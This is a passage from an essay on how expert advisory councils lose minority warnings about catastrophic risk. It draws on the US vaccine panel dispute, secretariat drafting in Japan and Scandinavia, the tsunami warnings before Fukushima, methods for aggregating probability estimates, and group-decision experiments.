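That is a reasonable line, because without something like it a minister could appoint cranks in the name of diversity. But it shifts the argument to who counts as an expert. Murphy found too little expertise in a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both shortly before his appointment, and in a biochemist whose work on mRNA, the molecule used in some COVID vaccines, dated from the 1980s and 1990s. He was probably right about a committee that deals only with vaccines.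 For a new technology with no settled discipline, the same test could exclude someone from a neighbouring field who sees a danger that insiders have missed.

The ruling blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees but did not reinstate the 17 members he had dismissed. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) describes a hearing on 6 October 2026 at which the government's lawyer said the committee could not meet because the court might block any new appointments too. The government had appealed only the block on appointees, not the parts of the ruling that set aside the new committee's votes and the cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule. The chief appeals judge, David Barron, also seemed doubtful about the block, and said the order did not explain why it was legally justified.

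By then the committee had cancelled two meetings. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the plaintiffs, reported in *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) that advice on seasonal vaccines and on measles vaccination during the current outbreak had stalled. A new charter in June had also narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. The department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December.

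### Whether ministers should replace councils

There is a decent case for letting ministers replace their advisers. Ministers answer for the decision, and they are unlikely to listen to advisers they distrust. A council chosen by a previous government may carry that government's preferences, and long service, which Japan caps at ten years, can make members too comfortable with the agency they advise. Anyone who accepted Regan's clearing of the EPA boards in 2021 also cannot object to the 2025 dismissals merely because they removed every member. Barbati-Dajches distinguishes the two cases by the Trump administration's wider record, but it is more useful to compare whom each government appoints and how it finds them.

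Dismissals may teach the remaining members to keep quiet, but the evidence for this argument against them is thin. NASA's panel gave its strongest warning after the agency had adopted the term limit, when the panel's longest-serving members presumably knew they were leaving. People may speak more freely once they have nothing to lose, or the shuttle's problems may simply have been getting worse. Some of Kennedy's appointees were evidently willing to vote against his known wishes, even though they had just seen him dismiss an entire committee. In December 2025 they split 8 to 3 on whether to stop routinely recommending hepatitis B vaccination at birth for babies whose mothers test negative.

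Still, the people most likely to be deterred are those on other committees and those deciding whether to apply, and there is almost no record of their silence. The lack of good evidence of deterrence is therefore only mildly reassuring.

Replacing a whole council can also lose a warning without frightening anyone. Take a council of 12 with two worried members, in a field where 10 percent of experts share the worry. If the minister replaces everyone at random, the chance that no worried member remains is 28 percent, as before. If he replaces only three members at random, the chance is about 3 percent, because both worried members must be among the three (a chance of 10 in 220) and all three newcomers must be unworried. The gap narrows as more of the original members leave, but until then the newcomers have to sit with the worried members and hear their reasons. A minister who replaces three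 members a year can still have an entirely new council in four years.

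## Who writes the drafts

Council members seldom write the reports themselves. Most serve part-time, so the secretariat writes them. In Japan and the Nordic countries, the secretariat's staff usually come from the ministry that asked for the advice.

Suwa (2023), who has sat on several Japanese councils, describes the work of the labour council's secretariat in *The Labor Policy Council*. The secretariat picks the neutral members, prepares the reference papers, sets the agenda with the chair and chooses the meeting dates. It also writes the minutes, handles public comments, and drafts the report and then the outline of any bill. Between meetings, its officials negotiate with unions, employers, other ministries and members of parliament. Suwa is surely right to doubt that a council of part-timers could function without this work.

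Each of these tasks also gives officials some control over a warning. Members mostly discuss what is in the briefing papers, so a member who fears a danger they omit has to bring her own evidence and ask for time to discuss it. The first draft matters even more, because its text stays unless somebody objects, and a member who wants to add a warning has to propose it, word it and persuade the others. If a long draft arrives two days before the last meeting, a member with a full-time job may read only the summary and miss the chance to do this.

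### How a warning shrinks

Suppose an engineer tells a council that a ten-metre wave would flood a reactor's emergency generators and could lead to a meltdown. In the meeting summary, this becomes "some members expressed concern about flooding", and in the draft report, flooding "merits further research". An official could defend both changes, since summaries have to be short and nobody opposes research. The draft's wording is true, and the engineer would look unreasonable if she voted against it, but a minister reading it would no longer learn that anything is wrong.

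Researchers rarely see how drafts change, because they seldom get the successive versions. Some of the best direct evidence comes from Hesstvedt and Christensen's interviews in Norway. One researcher who had served on a commission said the secretariat had rewritten major parts of a chapter between meetings, deleting points the members had agreed on and adding new ones. "Who had really decided this?" the researcher wondered. Several others said that secretaries had changed the text without asking for approval. Members can restore a deleted passage only if they notice it is missing. These accounts are one side's recollections, and a secretary might remember the same changes as correcting mistakes.

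### What Japan reformed and what it left alone

The Japanese Cabinet's 1999 plan to reduce the number of councils was part of a reorganisation of the ministries that took effect in January 2001. The plan recorded the complaint that ministries hide behind the councils. The Cabinet wanted to make clear that ministers, not councils, were responsible for policy. It also hoped to reduce ministries' protectiveness of their own territory, which critics said the councils encouraged.

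According to *Establishing a System with More Effective Political Leadership*, by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, the cuts reduced the number of councils from 211 to 90, and the number that deliberated on basic policy from 176 to 29. The total later rose. Yamaya's *Councils, policy analysis and policy evaluation* counts 118 formal councils in July 2012 and adds that nobody can count the informal ones.

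The plan left the drafting with the ministries. Under guidelines the Japanese Cabinet attached to it, an existing department of the ministry does a council's administrative work unless there is a special need for a separate secretariat. A minister who refers a question to a council is supposed to list the points to examine and may set a deadline. The council reports its progress to the minister, who can respond with an opinion while the members are still deliberating. If outsiders ask to be heard or complain about how the council is run, the ministry sorts their requests before passing them on.

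Other parts of the guidelines help dissenters by letting members who still disagree after a full discussion set out several opinions side by side instead of forcing a unanimous conclusion. This protects a disagreement that lasts until the end but does little for a point that dropped out of the second draft. The guidelines also bar informal study meetings from voting or presenting their views as a collective conclusion. A ministry that consults one of these meetings can therefore collect expert opinions without risking a joint report it dislikes.

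More recently, *Japan Reducing Govt Councils* (Jiji Press, 27 December 2025) reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government was merging and abolishing councils set up by its predecessors. In late November, the prime minister or chief cabinet secretary headed 88 councils in the Cabinet Secretariat alone, up from 39 in early 2015. Some had not met for more than two years, yet officials still had to report on them. The government wanted to reduce bloat and was considering a rule that would close future councils automatically. Because politicians led these councils, the cuts are weak evidence about whether outside experts can challenge a ministry.

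### Do Japanese councils only ratify?

In *The vital need for a mature policy market*, Adachi writes that officials choose the members of Japanese councils, often arbitrarily, and regularly lead the discussion through their secretariat work. He quotes a 1985 complaint by the scholar Sato that councils usually follow a script and act as a mouthpiece for the government. He reports that most political scientists still have a low opinion of councils, including some who have served on them.

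Yamaya's more specific explanation is that most members do not know the methods of policy analysis. He argues that they can check the figures that officials or hired think tanks give them but cannot test the analysis behind those figures, so councils ratify the analysis even when nobody is silenced. This argument is weaker for seismologists reading earthquake data than for laypeople reading performance indicators, though even seismologists may be unable to check an estimate of what a seawall would cost. Adachi draws partly on Yamaya's work, so their agreement should not count as two separate findings.

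Other scholars have found real conflict in the councils. *Advice and consent* (Schwartz, 1998) follows three government decisions of the late 1980s through the council system and examines how it helped settle disputes between economic groups, drawing on committee reports and interviews with many participants. The political scientist T. J. Pempel, reviewing the book, described councils as the place where much of the "thrashing and conciliation" among Japan's powerful interest groups happens.

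One of Schwartz's cases was the revision of the Labor Standards Act that gradually cut the standard working week from 48 hours to 40. Suwa also considers it a success. A study group prepared a proposal, unions and employers bargained over it at length in the council, and the government respected the outcome. Suwa thinks it would be "rash" to conclude from the officials' drafting that only their wishes count. Members keep checking the drafts, and the secretariat revises them over several meetings and in private exchanges. A member who still disagrees may demand a note in the report.

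Both descriptions can be accurate, because the labour council is unusual. Ten of its 30 regular members come from lists compiled by the main union confederation and ten from lists compiled by the main business federation. The ministry formally appoints these members but does not really choose them, and each is backed by an organisation with enough staff to read a draft closely. In the councils of other ministries that Suwa attended, senior officials usually sat on either side of the chair, but in the labour council they sit opposite, so they cannot whisper or pass a note to the chair when the debate turns against them.

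The ten remaining members, the neutral experts, have no organisation behind them. Suwa counted 26 statements by union members, 24 by employers and 13 by the neutral experts at one committee meeting in October 2019, and eight, seven and one at another that December. He suggests several innocent reasons for the experts' lower counts, including their role as mediators and the fact that some had already given their opinions in a preparatory study group. He also quotes a former senior Cabinet Office official, Naotaka Oki, who thought that people who "insist on their own opinion" make poor council members, as do people who have no opinions.

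The evidence of bargaining shows that officials can't easily leave a union's views out of a report, but this offers limited reassurance to a scientist with a minority warning about a rare catastrophe. She is more like one of the neutral experts, with nobody to threaten a walkout on her behalf. People without a strong organisation have struggled on other councils too. *Making Policy with Bureaucrats and Experts* (2016) examines why including citizen representatives on Japanese pension councils did not give civil society more power.

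Officials can also use a council to persuade other people. In *Shingikai and Bureaucracy*, a 1995 post to a scholars' forum, Hiwatari suggested that bureau chiefs tend to create ad hoc councils when they want a major change and must win over interest groups. By his own account he was writing off the top of his head, but the pattern fits the labour case, in which officials wanted a shorter week and needed employers to accept it. More recently, Suwa writes, the prime minister's office has settled the outline of labour reforms before the labour council meets, leaving the council to work out the details as a kind of "subcontractor". The officials who draft for the council may then themselves be ratifying somebody else's decision.

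### The Nordic commissions

Ministry officials do much of the drafting in Norway as well. Of the 1,452 secretaries in Hesstvedt and Christensen's data, 63 percent were ministry civil servants and 6 percent were academics. The average commission had 3.5 secretaries, about half of them from the ministry that had appointed it. The finance ministry supplied more secretaries than other ministries. It also put more senior officials on the commissions as members. An interviewee said one of them "was there to keep watch".

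An academic who chaired a finance ministry commission told the secretaries that they worked for him, not for the ministry. He said they were furious. Yet most of the academics interviewed valued the secretaries' knowledge of the subject. It would be hard to staff a commission on tax or reactor safety without people who had worked on those subjects in government. The finance ministry may also have more experts to lend. The counts cannot show how often secretaries removed anything important.

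Swedish secretaries are also usually civil servants from the middle ranks of ministries and agencies. According to Pronin, they help draft the report, although the ordinance governing commissions does not define their role. The commission formally employs its secretaries and has a legal status similar to that of an independent agency, which limits the ministry's control. The commissioners also often vote yes or no on questions from the chair, which limits that control further by making it harder to reverse an agreed point through editing.

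Swedish governments exert more of their control through instructions. The Cabinet can issue further directives while a commission is working, and *Conflict-resolvers or tools of electoral struggle* finds that governments increasingly did so. SNS's *The dramatic decline of parliamentary commissions* reports that inquiries with members from all the major parties had fallen to under 20 percent of the total by 1990 and to about 3 percent by 2016, while inquiries by a single special investigator became more common. A special investigator has help from secretaries and specialists but decides alone, with no fellow commissioners to notice a missing paragraph. The specialists can still record a dissenting opinion.

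Denmark now appoints far fewer commissions than it did in the 1970s. As a result, drafting has probably moved entirely into the ministries, where no outside member sees the text change.

### The tsunami warnings before Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant case shows how drafting can affect a warning about catastrophe. Between 2002 and 2009, four Japanese government panels dealt with the danger of a large earthquake or tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi or other nuclear plants, and officials served as the secretariat of each panel.

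The Earthquake Research Committee, which science ministry officials serve, published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench on 31 July 2002. It concluded that a "tsunami earthquake", which produces a much larger wave than its shaking would suggest, could occur anywhere along about 800 kilometres of the trench. This included the stretch off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. The committee counted three such earthquakes in roughly 400 years, an average of one every 133 years. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20 percent. The committee put the chance for any particular 200-kilometre stretch at about 6 percent.

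Kunihiko Shimazaki, the seismologist who led the work, testified in 2018 that Cabinet Office officials responsible for disaster planning had objected shortly before publication. The published version kept the finding but, over Shimazaki's opposition, added a paragraph to the preface, where readers would see it first. The paragraph cautioned that records of past earthquakes were limited, that the probabilities and magnitudes therefore contained errors, and that anyone using them for disaster planning should take this into account. In March 2003 the committee also graded its confidence in the probability as C, or "somewhat low".

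The caution was accurate, because three earthquakes are very few and seismologists disagreed about where and how the one in 1611 had happened. But the same shortage of records made it just as uncertain that the sea off Fukushima was safe, and the preface contained no warning to planners against assuming it was.

The next panel worked under the Central Disaster Prevention Council, which includes ministers as well as experts and which the Prime Minister's Office of Japan lists as an advisory body on important policies. From 2003 the panel chose which earthquakes the region should prepare for. The Cabinet Office, whose officials had asked for the caution, was the panel's secretariat. It proposed concentrating on earthquakes known to have recurred, which left out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. Shimazaki and some other members objected, but the proposal stood, and the panel's report of January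 2006 omitted the scenario.

There was a case for this rule, because seawalls and evacuation routes are expensive and a coast that has flooded repeatedly has a strong claim to them. The rule suits a nuclear plant much less well, because one rare flood there can do so much damage. The panel was planning for towns, but its omission later made the 2002 assessment look less credible to people deciding about reactors. One government committee had adopted the assessment's finding as its own, but it was a minority view in the next committee.

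Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist at Kobe University, had warned since 1997 that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster. He sat on a third panel, which was revising the earthquake safety guidelines for reactors. He resigned at its last meeting, in August 2006. He thought the draft was too weak on hidden faults near plants, and he called the panel's refusal to reopen it unscientific. His dispute with the panel was mainly about faults and shaking, though people sometimes list his resignation among the tsunami warnings. The panel's guidelines dealt with tsunamis in a single sentence near the end.

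The fourth panel, under the industry ministry, reviewed the plants against those guidelines. In June 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked why Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had not considered the Jogan earthquake of 869. Its tsunami had left sand several kilometres inland on the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. The company's representative replied that the earthquake had not caused much recorded damage. Okamura persisted and raised the earthquake again at the next meeting. The regulator's officials said they would deal with tsunamis later in the review.

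The interim report that July approved the company's assessment of ground shaking. Okamura had asked why the company was ignoring a known disaster, but the report mentioned only that researchers were studying the Jogan tsunami and that the operator should respond appropriately to their results, without setting a deadline.

Neither the panel nor the public knew that Tokyo Electric's engineers had already applied the 2002 assessment to the plant in 2008 and calculated a wave reaching 15.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood on ground ten metres above the sea. The company's managers decided to ask a civil engineering society to study the method before acting, and did not give the regulator the figure until 7 March 2011.

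Four days earlier, science ministry officials had shown Tokyo Electric and two other utilities a draft of a new long-term assessment that discussed the Jogan earthquake. Tokyo Electric asked the officials to adjust wording that might suggest such earthquakes happened repeatedly. The officials prepared a revision stressing that more research was needed. On 11 March a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a wave of about 15 metres over the site. The plant lost nearly all its power, and three reactors melted down.

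In July 2012, a parliamentary inquiry chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa published its report on the Fukushima nuclear accident, which his foreword called "a profoundly manmade disaster". The inquiry found that the plant's operator and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulator also knew that the operator had done nothing about this risk, but gave it no specific instructions. The inquiry also found that in the early 1990s, when a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission was considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power, the commission asked plant operators to write the explanation of why they did not need to.

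### What the courts made of the warnings

About 3,700 people who had lived in the affected area sued the state in the four cases that reached the Supreme Court. High courts had found the state liable in three of the four. On 17 June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable.

The majority reasoned that if the industry minister had ordered the company to act on the 2002 assessment, the company would probably have built a seawall designed for the tsunami it had calculated. The real earthquake was far larger than the assessment had assumed, and the water came from the east as well as from the south-east, where the calculated wave was highest. The wall would probably not have kept the water out, so the majority could not conclude that the minister's inaction had caused the accident. They did not need to decide whether the state should have foreseen the tsunami.

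Justice Mamoru Miura wrote a long dissent, arguing that the assessment was a reasonable basis for regulation and that the minister should have acted on it. He thought a careful regulator would have required more than a wall while the plant remained exposed, including watertight doors and other protection for the buildings that held the electrical equipment. He concluded that these measures would probably have prevented a similar accident.

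Miura has the better argument about precaution, since nobody building a wall could be sure how high the wave would be. The majority's point about the earthquake's size is still a fair warning against hindsight. The assessment was right that Fukushima was exposed, but it did not predict an earthquake nearly as large as the one that came.

The edits and omissions also had legal consequences. Prosecutors had to rely on the 2002 assessment in the criminal case against Tokyo Electric's former executives, which ended in March 2025 when the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals. The judges doubted that the assessment had been a strong enough warning, partly because the committee had rated its own confidence as low and other public bodies had not fully adopted it.

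## How a panel turns different views into one text

A warning that stays in the draft must still be accepted under the panel's decision rule, which may be consensus, a vote or the chair's decision. For example, two members of a council of twelve might think a reactor is much more dangerous than the other ten do.

Under a consensus rule, the two dissenters can refuse to sign, which gives them more power than they would have in a majority vote. But the other ten can refuse as well, so the likely outcome is a sentence both sides can tolerate, such as "a severe accident cannot be excluded". That is true of every reactor, so the minister learns almost nothing from it. Refusing to sign also means holding up everyone else's work, which many people are reluctant to do.

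If the council votes, the two dissenters lose 10 to 2, but neither side has to soften its view to suit the other. The two may be able to explain their own reasons in the report, as the biosecurity board's dissenters did in 2012.

A chair who decides alone can side with the minority or drop its view without a vote. A little experimental evidence supports letting one person decide. Jason Collins' *Improving deliberation* describes a study in which the psychologist Janet Sniezek compared ways of making numerical estimates. Groups that let one member decide reduced their error by 7.5 percent, against 2.3 percent for the Delphi method (anonymous estimates over several rounds) and 0.8 percent for consensus. The groups seemed good at spotting their best member, but after the discussion these deciders moved towards the group average, which made their own estimates worse. The groups were also small,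 and a council's chair is usually appointed by a minister rather than chosen by colleagues who have seen how accurate she is.

### Ten members at 0.1 percent and two at 10 percent

Suppose ten panel members put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent, two put it at 10 percent, and the council wants a single figure. The median, the middle value when the answers are ranked, is 0.1 percent. The arithmetic mean is (10 × 0.1 + 2 × 10) / 12, or 1.75 percent.

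A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ten give odds of 1 to 999 and the two give odds of 1 to 9. The geometric mean is the twelfth root of the product of all twelve odds, ((1/999)^10 × (1/9)^2)^(1/12), which is about 0.0022 and corresponds to a probability of about 0.22 percent.

If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected death toll is 1,000 using the median of the experts' probability estimates, about 2,200 using the geometric mean and 17,500 using the arithmetic mean. A council could report any of these figures without anyone changing their mind about the reactor.

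Using the median is defensible when extreme answers are probably mistakes or attempts to sway the result. It is in effect a majority vote on a number. On a panel of twelve, the five members with the highest estimates could all raise them to 90 percent without changing the median. It is therefore a poor choice when only a few members may have understood the danger.

The arithmetic mean suits a council that thinks one camp understands the reactor correctly but can't tell which. If each member is equally likely to be right, there is a 10 in 12 chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 2 in 12 chance that it is 10 percent, so the mean is 1.75 percent. But the two dissenters contribute 95 percent of that result, which gives a member who wants attention a strong incentive to exaggerate.

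The case for the geometric mean of the odds is that evidence multiplies odds. Suppose a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Everyone's odds should rise tenfold, and the geometric mean then rises tenfold too, so the council gets the same answer whether it combines its views before or after the test. With the arithmetic mean, the council ends up at 15 percent if it averages before the test and at just under 10 percent if it averages afterwards. But the geometric mean lets anyone who is extremely confident that nothing will happen pull the council's estimate down sharply.

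| Method | Original panel | The two say 50% instead of 10% | One of the ten says one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.22% | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.75% | 8.4% | 1.74% |

In the last column, one very confident member pulls the geometric mean below the figure that nine of his colleagues gave, even though the two worried members are still on the panel.

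All these calculations treat the twelve members as separate sources of information. If the ten rely on the same database of past accidents, their estimates are closer to one opinion than to ten. Counting each camp once raises the arithmetic mean to about 5 percent and the geometric mean to about 1 percent.

For a dispute about how a reactor might fail, the arithmetic mean seems the best of the three, because the main uncertainty is over which camp is right. Still, the council would do better to report both figures. Many reports instead use a phrase like "most members consider it unlikely", which is accurate but hides a hundredfold disagreement. Even the two dissenters consider the catastrophe unlikely, since 10 percent is well below even odds. A sentence stating that ten members put the risk near 1 in 1,000 and two near 1 in 10, and explaining why, is barely longer and lets the minister apply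 her own threshold for acting.

### Facts that only one member knows

No method of averaging helps if nobody's estimate reflects all the evidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each would therefore vote "guilty". If they shared what they knew, they would have three exonerating facts against two incriminating ones and might well acquit.

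On a reactor council, one member could easily know that the emergency generators are in the basement, another that the coast has flooded before, and a third that the batteries last only eight hours. If none of them is alarmed, there is no minority warning until somebody puts the facts together.

Psychologists call it a hidden profile when a group's members together have the facts that point to the best choice, but no member has enough of them to see it alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. One candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. In 18 groups, every member read everything about all three, and 83 percent of these groups chose the best candidate. In 38 other groups, each member read only two of the best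 candidate's good points but all four of his bad ones. Only 18 percent of these groups chose him, although the members had every fact between them and the experimenters had warned them that others might know things they didn't.

Discussion mostly strengthened members' memory of good points about the eventual winner that most of them had known from the start. All seven successful groups happened to begin with at least two members who already preferred the best candidate. This result may not carry over to two dissenters on a larger council, because two people are half of a group of four but only a sixth of a group of twelve.

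Later researchers repeated the finding many times. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of these studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, the meta-analysis found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all the facts. Larger groups talked for longer but spent more of the discussion on facts they already shared. Even when Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people to find the best candidate, their groups did worse than if they had guessed.

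Disagreement at the start helps a group decide well. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Groups that began united behind a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began divided did better even when all three members were wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. They did better still if one member already favoured the right candidate. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, half the groups succeeded when all three members disagreed with one another, but only 5 percent did when a lone dissenter disagreed with the other two.

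It is uncertain how much of this carries over to expert councils, whose members have months instead of an hour or so, read written evidence, and usually know who specialises in what. But expertise alone doesn't remove the problem. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of three physicians discussed two hypothetical cases, and they too raised shared facts earlier and more often than unshared ones. Their diagnoses improved when they brought out the unshared facts.

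Standing councils may have an advantage over one-off commissions because their members know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that when each member held different clues, groups of people who knew each other were better than strangers at identifying a suspect. However, *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups overlook fewer of the facts that only some members know when they believe the problem has a provable answer. A council estimating the chance of a meltdown has no such belief, so it may overlook more of these facts.

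The experimenters also made sure that the neglected facts pointed to the right choice. Their results are good evidence that groups overlook what only one member knows, but they can't show how often a real council would reach a better conclusion by listening to its most worried member.

### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

A council whose members all agree could appoint one of them to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement and describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

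In the first experiment, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favoured a low sum, below $150,000. The experimenters had secretly written all the messages each participant received from the others. In some groups, one supposed member argued sincerely for a high sum. In others he made the same arguments, but the participant knew that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting what they already believed.

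The second experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate on a management problem. Everyone knew that one of the devil's advocates believed what he was arguing, but only the sincere dissenter led the others to produce more solutions and more creative ones. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat someone playing a role differently, partly because they can't hope to change his mind.

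Her experiments measured thoughts and ideas, but a council also needs to be right, and devil's advocates look better on that measure. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal friction. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that likewise found assigned dissent improved group decisions. These results are compatible with hers if an assigned critic is better than none and a sincere one is better still. A ministry therefore can't make up for leaving worried experts off a council by assigning a member who isn't worried to argue their case.

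### Why experts close ranks

Even a sincere dissenter may decide it isn't worth disagreeing in public. Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, offer a mathematical model of why. In its simplest form, two experts decide whether to go ahead with a project that looks bad unless they learn something in its favour. Each privately forms a view of the project, and that view is always right if he is competent and no better than a coin toss if he isn't. Neither expert knows whether he is competent, and the outside world never learns whether the project was good.

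Two competent experts would always agree, so a disagreement proves that at least one is incompetent. Outsiders initially believe that each expert has a probability π of being competent. That probability becomes π(1 + π)/(1 + π²) if they learn that the two agreed, and π/(1 + π) if they learn that the two disagreed. Starting from 50 percent, agreement raises it to 60 percent for each expert and disagreement lowers it to 33 percent. Disagreement hurts the reputation of the expert who was right as much as that of the one who was wrong, so once they have made the decision, both want to claim they had thought the same all along.

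The model explains why two members out of twelve might keep quiet, whichever side they are on, but it doesn't imply that councils are too reassuring. The two experts in the model should go ahead with a project only if both like it, so going ahead is a sign that they agreed, while rejecting it could mean either agreement or a split. Going ahead therefore makes them look better, and experts who care enough about their reputations will sometimes do it despite mixed views. By the same logic, a council that everyone expects to be calm could gain from uniting behind an alarm.

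The best voting rule for the public may also depend on whether members can distort what they know. If they can't, requiring unanimity is best, because it gives the final say to the member who cares least about reputation. If they can, members who care much more about reputation will slant what they tell that member, and majority rule may give the council more honest information.

The model's weak point for catastrophic risks is its assumption that competent experts always agree. Excellent seismologists disagreed about the tsunami risk off Fukushima because records were so scarce, and a sensible outsider would not have thought less of them for it. Visser and Swank also note that some advisers, perhaps including academics, may want a reputation for independence, in which case they gain something by dissenting.

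Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested the model in a laboratory, where some people sat on two-member committees and others judged the members' ability. The judges thought better of committees that took the risky decision. But members whose pay depended on the judges' opinion took it against the evidence no more often than members whose pay didn't. About half also let their public statements reflect what they privately knew instead of putting up a united front, even though the judges gave higher marks to members who expressed more confidence. So the pressure seems real, but people give in to it less than the model predicts.

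### Voting one at a time or all at once

A council can also reduce the pressure to conform by changing how it votes. The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, which recommend whether to approve drugs and medical devices, often used to vote one member at a time, so the last voter knew how everyone else had voted. In 2007 the agency proposed simultaneous voting to avoid potential bias, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process*. The FDA's guidance cites economic research on bandwagons and herding. The votes stayed public (Urfalino and Costa, 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*), so members can still see afterwards who disagreed with them.

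The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from around 45 percent under the old method to 26 percent after the change. The agency was also revising its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time, which could account for some of the drop.

Newham and Midjord, in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to estimate how much members had been following each other. They found that around half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that members did so in about 9 percent of sequential votes. The second figure is presumably much lower because most members agreed with the earlier voters anyway.

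An expert who finds that six colleagues disagree with her has a reason to doubt herself, so following them can be rational. But if she votes with them, the agency counts her vote as a separate judgment even though it is partly a copy of theirs, and it may treat a 12 to 0 vote as much stronger evidence than it is.

Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of the discussion beforehand. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on the agency's panel for heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005, when the panel used both methods. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority under either method. This is puzzling because late speakers should have been the most likely to conform if members were simply copying each other. The early speakers may have set the majority's view, leaving the later ones to react to it.

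### Caution about dramatic results

Experts can also tone down a conclusion because it seems dramatic, whether or not anyone on the panel is arguing for something stronger. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists have done this, drawing on earlier comparisons of forecasts with events. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the panel's models had predicted.

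Brysse and colleagues call the pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They attribute it to the fact that scientists value restraint, so they ask for more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Fear of attack may contribute, since critics have often accused climate scientists of alarmism.

The record is more mixed than the phrase suggests. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred, and its median forecast of sea level rise was too high. Later temperature forecasts were about right. The comparisons cover few quantities and often use the same data, and Brysse and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible. In a review for Science Feedback, the climate researcher Alexis Berg rejected a stronger version of the claim, made in a newspaper article, and argued that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

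The example of permafrost is more troubling than the forecasts that proved wrong. Permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and some of it will escape as the ground thaws, which would add to the warming. As of 2009, no IPCC projection had included this effect. Leaving out a danger because nobody can estimate it well gives the same total as assuming it is zero, though almost nobody believed the permafrost effect was zero.

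A council can reasonably require strong evidence before asserting something as surprising as a coming catastrophe. Without that evidence, it can still give a probability and admit that the evidence is poor. This may be difficult under a consensus rule, because any member who finds the number too dramatic can hold out for a vaguer sentence, and usually nobody holds out for a more frightening one.

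### The case for consensus

Frederick Anderson, a lawyer who had served on National Academy of Sciences panels and boards for 30 years, defended consensus in *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003). He wanted panels to hold more of their discussions in private, where scientists could drop positions they had taken publicly and use peer pressure to correct a colleague whose argument was weak or who had an interest in the outcome. He thought dissenting statements detract from a report and may give interest groups a last chance for "grandstanding".

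The Academy also sends drafts to outside reviewers, and a separate committee decides whether the panel has adequately answered their comments. Anderson reported that this review had led panels to rewrite reports and change major conclusions, but he acknowledged that his views were impressionistic and that nobody had collected data.

An agreed text is also easier to use. A minister who receives twelve separate opinions can choose the one that suits her and claim to be following expert advice. That is harder when all twelve experts have signed one text. She may lack the time or training to judge between a majority of ten and a minority of two, and it is fair to expect the council to do some of that judging for her. If a council attached every member's private fear to its reports, officials would soon stop reading them.

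Consensus filters out errors better when the other members can check the claim. If the two got to 10 percent by misplacing a decimal point, their colleagues would probably find the mistake, and the council would be right to report 0.1 percent. But if their estimate came from long experience of how operators behave at night, which nobody else on the panel shares, they would face the same pressure to accept 0.1 percent even though nobody had shown they were wrong. The outside reviewers might not catch this either, since everyone on the panel would already have agreed to the draft they receive.

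## Whether dissent is written down and published

How much the minister learns about the two dissenters on the council of twelve depends on how the final report records their disagreement.

A vote count of 10 to 2 shows that members disagreed but not what they disagreed about. A sentence such as "two members considered the risk much higher" shows the direction of the disagreement, but not who the two members are or what they know, and the majority usually controls the wording. A footnote can attach the objection to a particular number, though anyone who reads only the summary will miss it. In a signed minority opinion, the dissenters explain their reasons in their own words. They can also publish a separate report, which can be as long as they like but lacks the council's authority and may come out too late to matter.

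Some disagreements are too broad for a footnote. The National Academy of Sciences' *Minority Statement* (1992), attached to a report on research misconduct, rejected the report's whole tone as unbalanced in its treatment of scientists and institutions, and objected to its definition of misconduct.

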